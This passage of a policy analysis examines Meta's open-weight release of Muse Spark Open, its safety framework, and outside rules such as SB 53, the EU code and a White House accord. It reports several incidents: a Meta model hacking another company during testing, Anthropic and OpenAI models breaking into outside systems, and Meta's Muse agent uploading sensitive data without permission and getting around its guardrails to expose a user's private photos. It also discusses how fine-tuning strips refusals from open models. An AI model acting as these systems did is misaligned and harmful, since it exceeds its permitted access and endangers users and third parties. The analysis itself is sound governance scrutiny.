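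Meta could protect version 1.1 with filters and account monitoring on its own servers. People who download Muse Spark Open get only the safeguards built into the weights, which have to make up for the missing filters and monitoring.

In August, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Such an incident bears on two of the framework's domains because it concerns both what a model can do to real networks and whether its developer can contain it. Meta does not mention the incident in its release post for Muse Spark Open, and it did not describe the weeks between August and October as a response to it. An incident during testing does not by itself show that a model is too dangerous to publish, because a badly isolated test environment may be the cause. Even so, a reader deciding whether to trust the cybersecurity rating would want to know whether the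 model involved was related to Muse Spark Open and whether Meta changed its training afterwards.

### Filtered data as an explanation

Meta's most convincing reason to change its mind would be that the open model lacks the knowledge that made the first one dangerous. Developers can try to keep that knowledge out of a model by filtering hazardous material from its training data.

However, Meta had already filtered the data for the first Muse Spark. When it launched that model in April, Meta said the model refused biological and chemical requests because of data filtering, safety training and guardrails around the model. Testers still found enough ability to justify a high rating.

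Meta may have filtered training data more thoroughly for later versions, but it did not describe filtering as a difference between Muse Spark Open and the related closed models. It is unlikely to have filtered specially for the open release, because the models share a base model. Removing dangerous biology from the open model's training data would also have removed it from Muse Spark 1.3's.

### Safety training and what survives retraining

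Additional safety training is the only change that Meta has named. According to the PyTorch post, Meta wanted the model to withstand misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This responds fairly directly to Wang's objection in May that an open release would lose the guardrails in Meta's products. If the model refuses reliably, a person who downloads it and simply asks for help with a weapon should get no more help than a user of Meta's app would.

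Safeguards may not hold against someone who retrains the model. In earlier research, small amounts of fine-tuning undid both refusals and "unlearning". The public also quickly removed the safeguards from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without them had appeared since the model's release in August 2025.

These versions show that a model's refusals can be removed, but the number of such versions is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. Removing refusals doesn't give a model new knowledge, and most people who make or download these versions are probably not planning an attack. The catastrophic risk depends on how much a model without refusals helps someone who is planning one.

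OpenAI tried to measure this before it published gpt-oss. It delayed the release for further testing, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and judged that even this version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Its argument therefore did not depend on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues thought the approach sensible but objected that OpenAI had set the standard itself, without outside oversight, and that the comparison shifts with each new release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

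Meta's public case for Muse Spark Open relies much more on the safeguards. If the detailed results include a test after hostile retraining, its score would be the most important number Meta has published about the model.

Researchers are working on safeguards that resist retraining, and some have reported progress. Carefully filtering training data has made it harder to teach open models harmful behaviour from a few examples. Other researchers have tried training methods meant to make tampering difficult. Critics say that these methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker, but Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss them. Meta has not said that it used such a method, and its description of the extra training would fit ordinary refusal training.

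Retraining does take more hardware for a model as large as Muse Spark Open. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives one H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, as the practical minimum for a light form of fine-tuning on Glimmer, and eight for retraining all the weights. Muse Spark Open's weights would fill about 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Holding them would take 21 such chips, before allowing any memory for training, though compression lowers that number.

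That puts retraining beyond most individuals, but a company or a well-funded group can rent the hardware, and only one of them has to post the result for others to use it. Meta's engineers also made retraining easier on the day of the release by adding Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, a tool for further training, so that developers could adapt the model to their needs. Most users are presumably honest developers, who benefit greatly from this, but somebody could use the same tool to train away the model's refusals.

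### A changed threshold or a changed comparison

Meta may also have changed the rule. It still cited the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in Glimmer's model card, but by the time it announced Muse Wonder on 12 October, it was using the name Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It therefore introduced the new framework, at least in public, in the weeks when it was preparing to open Muse Spark 1.2.

Under the April rules, mitigations for a high-risk open model had to withstand realistic attacks, including retraining. A new version of the rules would explain the release well if it required safeguards to hold only against people who use the model as published, or if it compared each model with the best open alternative. Meta mentions no such change in its release post, and the new framework may be the old one under another name. In that case, Meta either has evidence that the safeguards survive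 retraining or interpreted its own rule generously.

The marginal-risk argument had become stronger in the meantime. On the Virology Capabilities Test, open models had nearly caught up with the first Muse Spark by August:

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 26.1% |
| Muse Glimmer | Open | 37.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 41.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | Open | 43.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 48.0% |
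| First Muse Spark | Closed | 49.7% |

When Meta assessed Muse Spark in April, it scored about eight percentage points higher than Kimi K2.5. Its lead over Kimi K3 was less than two points, a gap that may not be meaningful because the scores come from separate Meta documents. By October, people could therefore download a model about as good at helping with virology as the one Meta had held back in the spring.

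Two facts limit how much this explains. Muse Spark Open is newer than the model in the table, so its score could be higher. Meta also had a good marginal-risk argument in April, yet it rated the first Muse Spark high and withheld the weights. If the same comparison justified a release in October, Meta had started to rely on it more.

Meta had used that comparison in August for Glimmer, to which its framework did not apply. It could easily do the same for a larger model.

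### Commercial reasons for the reversal

Meta's commercial position had changed more clearly than its safety evidence. In April it had one new model to show investors for its AI spending. By October it could sell Muse Wonder, and Muse Spark 1.2 was two releases behind. Open weights offered Meta a way to regain the influence among developers that Llama had once given it, and the new licence protected its API from large resellers.

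Muse Spark Open still had some value to rivals, however, because it has the same base as Muse Spark 1.3. A skilled competitor could retrain it and might recover much of the newer model's performance. If Meta had wanted to release only a model that had lost its value, it could have opened the original Muse Spark.

Meta announced on 10 August that it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, in the same week that Zuckerberg argued against leaving powerful AI in a few hands. This publicly committed Meta to a release before it had put out, or perhaps even finished, the version with extra safety training. Managers could still have cancelled the release after a bad test result, but that would have somewhat damaged Zuckerberg's credibility.

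The most favorable interpretation for Meta is that the framework shaped how it carried out the release. Meta spent time and computing power on extra safety training that developers were unlikely to pay for, and took longer than the few weeks it had promised. A company that ignored its pledges would have had no reason to do either, except to protect its reputation. Meta has not explained the delay, though, and ordinary engineering could account for much of it, since its engineers also had to prepare the model for Apple, AMD, Intel and Nvidia hardware by launch day.

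The safety framework may well have affected the model that Meta published. It seems less likely to have decided whether Meta published it, because the only publicly named change addresses casual misuse better than the danger Wang had described. A test after retraining could overturn this judgement, and outsiders can now run one without Meta's help because they have the weights.

### Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open, but it has not published Muse Wonder's weights. Meta offers the model through its API and its programming tool, Muse Code, and said paying subscribers to its Muse assistant would get it first. As with Muse Spark Open, Meta promised that a full safety report would follow soon.

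TechCentral.ie, citing Bloomberg, reported that Wang gave "security and performance" as reasons for generally not opening Meta's most advanced technology. He added that Meta wanted to keep offering good open alternatives. In May he had given a more specific reason, biological risk, based on a documented test result. "Performance" could mean that a more capable model is more dangerous, or that Meta does not want to give its best work to competitors.

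Meta has a documented safety concern about Muse Wonder, since it could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk rating without safeguards. But the same was probably true of Muse Spark Open, judging by Muse Spark 1.1, and Meta published that model. The clear difference between the two is that Muse Wonder is newer and better.

Keeping only the best model closed can still make people safer. Muse Spark 1.2 was in closed use for about two months before Meta opened its successor, which gave Meta time to discover misuse while it could still respond. Defenders can also use the stronger closed model, while attackers who want open weights have to use an older one. That advantage lasts only as long as the closed models from Meta and other developers stay well ahead of the ones they publish, and it is smaller for biology than for hacking.

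The policy is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's rhetoric. On the Sources podcast he suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, and TechCentral.ie contrasted this remark with Meta's treatment of Muse Wonder. He could reply that a model anybody can pay to use is not secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic could say the same about most of their models, and his August essay was aimed largely at companies like them.

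Under Wang's rule, a model becomes eligible for open release once Meta has a better one. A risk threshold depends on what the model can do, and a model that could help with a biological weapon in October 2026 can still do so a year later. The two rules will conflict when Muse Wonder is no longer Meta's most advanced model and developers start asking for its weights.

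## Later laws and pledges: what Meta refused, accepted or had to obey

Meta wrote the framework it applied to the Muse models and can change it. Since July 2025, the company has also had to respond to outside rules and proposals. It refused to sign the European Union's code of practice, signed an accord with the White House, and did not join its rivals' call to slow development. A California law, SB 53, is mandatory for Meta if it has trained a large enough model.

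| Instrument | Meta's position | Main demand | Who enforces it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Refused the code, must still obey the Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover |
| SB 53 | Must obey if it has trained a large enough model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
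| White House accord | Signed | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| Calls to pace development | Did not join | Slow down and admit embedded evaluators | Nobody | None for a company that never promised |

### The European code of practice

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models include transparency, a copyright policy and, for models that pose "systemic risk", safety and security standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025). A model falls into that group if its developer used at least 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then assess and mitigate the risks, but the Act does not specify how.

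The EU published its code of practice on 10 July 2025 to fill that gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, which aims to give signatories legal certainty (Reuters, 2025).

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced eight days later that Meta would not sign. He said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also thought it could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. OpenAI had already said it would sign, but Mistral and other European developers were also uneasy and had asked the EU to delay the Act itself by two years.

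Kaplan may have had a point about uncertainty, even though the document was meant to reduce it. A company that signs gets an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, but it may also take on duties that the Act doesn't clearly contain, without knowing how strictly officials will interpret them. A company that refuses can choose its own methods, but risks the Commission finding them inadequate.

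Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the Act. TechCentral.ie reports that the Commission can require assessments before a release and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover.

The Act exempts truly open-source models from some of the documentation, unless they pose systemic risk. At the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token, Muse Spark Open would reach the 10^25 threshold after about 40 trillion tokens of training and Muse Glimmer after about 56 trillion. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3.1, which passed the threshold easily because it used all 405 billion parameters for every token. Muse Spark Open could fall on either side, and Meta's training records would show which. Even if it is below the threshold, its restrictions on large hosting companies may disqualify it as truly open source. Glimmer has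 a better claim because it has an Apache licence.

Neither the threshold nor the exemption prohibits Meta from publishing weights. But Meta can't recall a model after publishing its weights, which makes the duty to mitigate systemic risk harder to meet, and an outside authority can reject Meta's view of how much mitigation is enough.

### What SB 53 requires

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Its strictest duties fall on a "large frontier developer". The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines this as a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must:

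- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it at least once a year
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same time
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
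- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework

The last duty has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which depend on how severe the violation is. For each $100 billion of a company's turnover, the EU could fine it 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

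SB 53 requires a company to keep its own safety promises. Meta's April 2026 framework allows it to deploy a high-risk model only after validating its mitigations. If SB 53 covers the model, releasing it without that validation would break the law as well as company policy. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the legal definition includes letting others modify and copy a model.

The law doesn't set a danger level at which a company must withhold a model, however. Meta chooses its own thresholds and may change them if it explains why. A legal duty to follow its own framework gives a company a reason to drop promises it might later find hard to keep. Meta removed the instructions "Stop development" and "Do not release" in its first revision after SB 53 took effect. There is no public evidence that the law prompted this, and Meta may have just wanted clearer wording. Still, the legal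 duty could have made the framework both easier to enforce and less strict.

It is also unclear whether or when the law began to apply to Meta. Muse Spark Open would need about 400 trillion tokens of ordinary training to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, about 25 times as many as Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) also count towards the total, and Meta may have used far more computing power on another model, such as Muse Wonder. Training one model above the threshold would make Meta a large frontier developer, but the publication duties would still apply only to models above it.

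### Whether law or Seoul explains the April framework

Meta added many of its current safety measures in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect and almost two years after it signed the Seoul commitments. Several of these additions closely match the law.

| Provision in the April framework | SB 53 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | Almost the same threshold | No computing threshold |
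| A justification for every change | Required for material changes, within 30 days | Companies should give reasons when their approach changes |
| Summaries of internal-use risks for the authorities | Required, normally every three months | No such report |
| Anonymous reports by employees, with updates and protection from retaliation | Required, with monthly updates | No such procedure |
| An explanation of redactions | Required where safe | Companies may withhold sensitive details |
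| Enough people, money and computing power for safety work | Not specified | Companies should assign resources |

The clause on employee reports is the strongest sign of the law's influence. Meta promises a way to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that arises from catastrophic risk. The California statute uses the same words. Meta also says "evolving regulatory requirements" may lead it to publish further preparedness reports.

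The law may have influenced the risk tests as well. SB 53's test is whether a model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, and Meta moved from "uniquely enable" towards "substantially contribute", which it defines as being a material factor. SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model, and Meta similarly began excluding general-purpose AI from its baseline. The link is less certain here than for employee reports, because critics had objected to the old baseline and Meta could have made the same changes without the law.

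The Seoul pledge still explains better than the law why Meta has a framework at all, since Meta published its first one 11 months before the law took effect. The pledge could also explain Meta's promise of resources. Neither the pledge nor the law required the numerical hacking tests or the "model spec" in which Meta promises to describe how each frontier model should behave. Those more likely came from the judgement of Meta's safety staff or pressure to keep up with rivals.

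Meta's text is looser than the statute in some places. Meta promises a preparedness report "in a timely manner", while SB 53 requires summaries by the time of deployment. A model card can meet this requirement, so the card for Muse Spark Open may have been enough even though the full report was still to come. The April change log is harder to reconcile with the statute, which requires a justification for changes, because the log gives no reasons. Meta partly explained the changes in a post the next day, but the statute doesn't specify how detailed a justification must be, so it is unclear whether the post would satisfy it.

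### The White House accord

Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Meta on 29 September 2026, alongside leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them too. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

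The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all recently disclosed testing incidents of roughly that kind.

The accord creates no legal duty. Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord* that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The four layers don't require a company to publish its auditor's findings or set a level of danger at which it must hold back a model. They also don't distinguish open releases from closed ones, although monitoring during deployment is hardly possible for open weights.

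An audit of controls could still be useful, because an outsider with access to Meta's internal records could check, for example, whether the company finished its tests before approving a release. Outsiders could not establish this for Llama 4 or Muse Spark. If SB 53 covers Meta, a materially false public claim about such an audit could also bring a financial penalty in California, even though the accord itself imposes none.

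In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence. The law firm Crowell & Moring was less enthusiastic. Its *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord's light approach with the president's June order for a voluntary scheme in which the government would examine frontier models before release.

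US officials met Meta and the accord's other signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. Outsiders can check whether Meta announces an auditor on time, but they will find it much harder to judge how much access the auditor gets or whether the minimum standards require anything that Meta wasn't already doing.

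### The call to slow down

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into outside systems over the summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*) that Anthropic had also committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman had promised to match this.

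Zuckerberg disagreed in a post on 15 September, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces in full. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) reported that he thought each laboratory had the responsibility and the incentive to go only as fast as it could train its models safely. He argued that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that companies face significant liability if their models cause harm.

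The argument about customers is convincing for accidents that hurt the customer, but not for deliberate misuse, because a criminal also wants an agent that does what he asks. The incentive to prevent misuse has to come from liability, which may be weak for open weights. A victim would have to trace the harm to a particular model, perhaps one a stranger had retrained, and then show that Meta was responsible.

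Amodei's proposal assumes that safety work can make a company lose its lead, so each company will hesitate to slow down unless the others do. Zuckerberg answers that safety increasingly wins customers, so no company needs to wait for the others. He may be right about some risks, but coordination matters most for precautions that customers don't notice or won't pay for.

Zuckerberg offered Meta's own conduct as an example, writing that it had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking its competitors to do the same. He was referring to a personal agent called Muse, which can send emails, make payments and book travel for its user, though some coverage took the name to mean Meta's most advanced model.

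The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* reported that Meta held the agent back in April to make it more secure and launched it in the United States on 8 September. Vishal Shah, a vice president of AI products, said the work had brought it up to Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance. In the week of the launch, employees testing the agent were still reporting serious faults, including one case in which it uploaded sensitive information without permission and another in which it got around its guardrails and exposed a user's private photographs.

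A delay of about five months was a serious setback for a product central to Zuckerberg's plans. It shows that Meta will hold back a launch over security, and also that it will go ahead with known problems. It is much weaker evidence of how Meta would handle catastrophic risk or open weights, because the product was closed and the danger was that it could leak customers' data. Commercial interest is enough to explain the decision, as Zuckerberg more or less acknowledged when he wrote that waiting was right "for people and for us".

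Zuckerberg replied that Meta already used independent evaluators "in several areas" and that other laboratories could "just do this too". Outside organisations tested Muse Spark, as its safety report describes, but a company can hire a specialist for one set of tests without letting anyone observe its day-to-day decisions. His post did not promise embedded evaluators, so at that point Meta had not matched Anthropic and OpenAI. The outside auditor in the accord is closer to an embedded evaluator, but isn't required to work inside the company. It is unclear whether Meta has since gone further.

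Zuckerberg also said Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than racing to build AI that improves itself, but he gave no percentage. A share is also a loose limit on a growing company. If Meta kept 20 percent of its computing power for research and tripled the total, its research capacity would triple too.

### What Meta accepts

Meta has been readier to accept rules that leave the important definitions to the company. Under the Seoul commitments it sets its own thresholds, and under the accord it runs its own controls and works with an auditor. The European code, which Meta refused, was also voluntary, but it would have held Meta to other people's interpretation of the AI Act, backed by a regulator. Even SB 53, which Meta had to obey, mostly requires a company to follow rules it wrote for itself.

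Meta explains this as a matter of principle and good sense. Kaplan presented the refusal in Europe as a defence of innovation against overreaching rules. Zuckerberg holds that each company should answer for its own technology, and the accord opens with a very similar statement, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". He also holds that a positive future depends on a balance of power among many developers.

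One reasonable argument for this position is that a common rule may suit closed models better than open ones, for example if it relies on monitoring after release. A company that knows its own models may also spot dangers that a general code doesn't cover. But if each company defines what counts as safe, outsiders can only hold Meta to its own standard, and the April revision shows how quickly that standard can change. The minimum controls due in January 2027 could be an exception if the signatories write them together and in enough detail for an auditor to fail a signatory.
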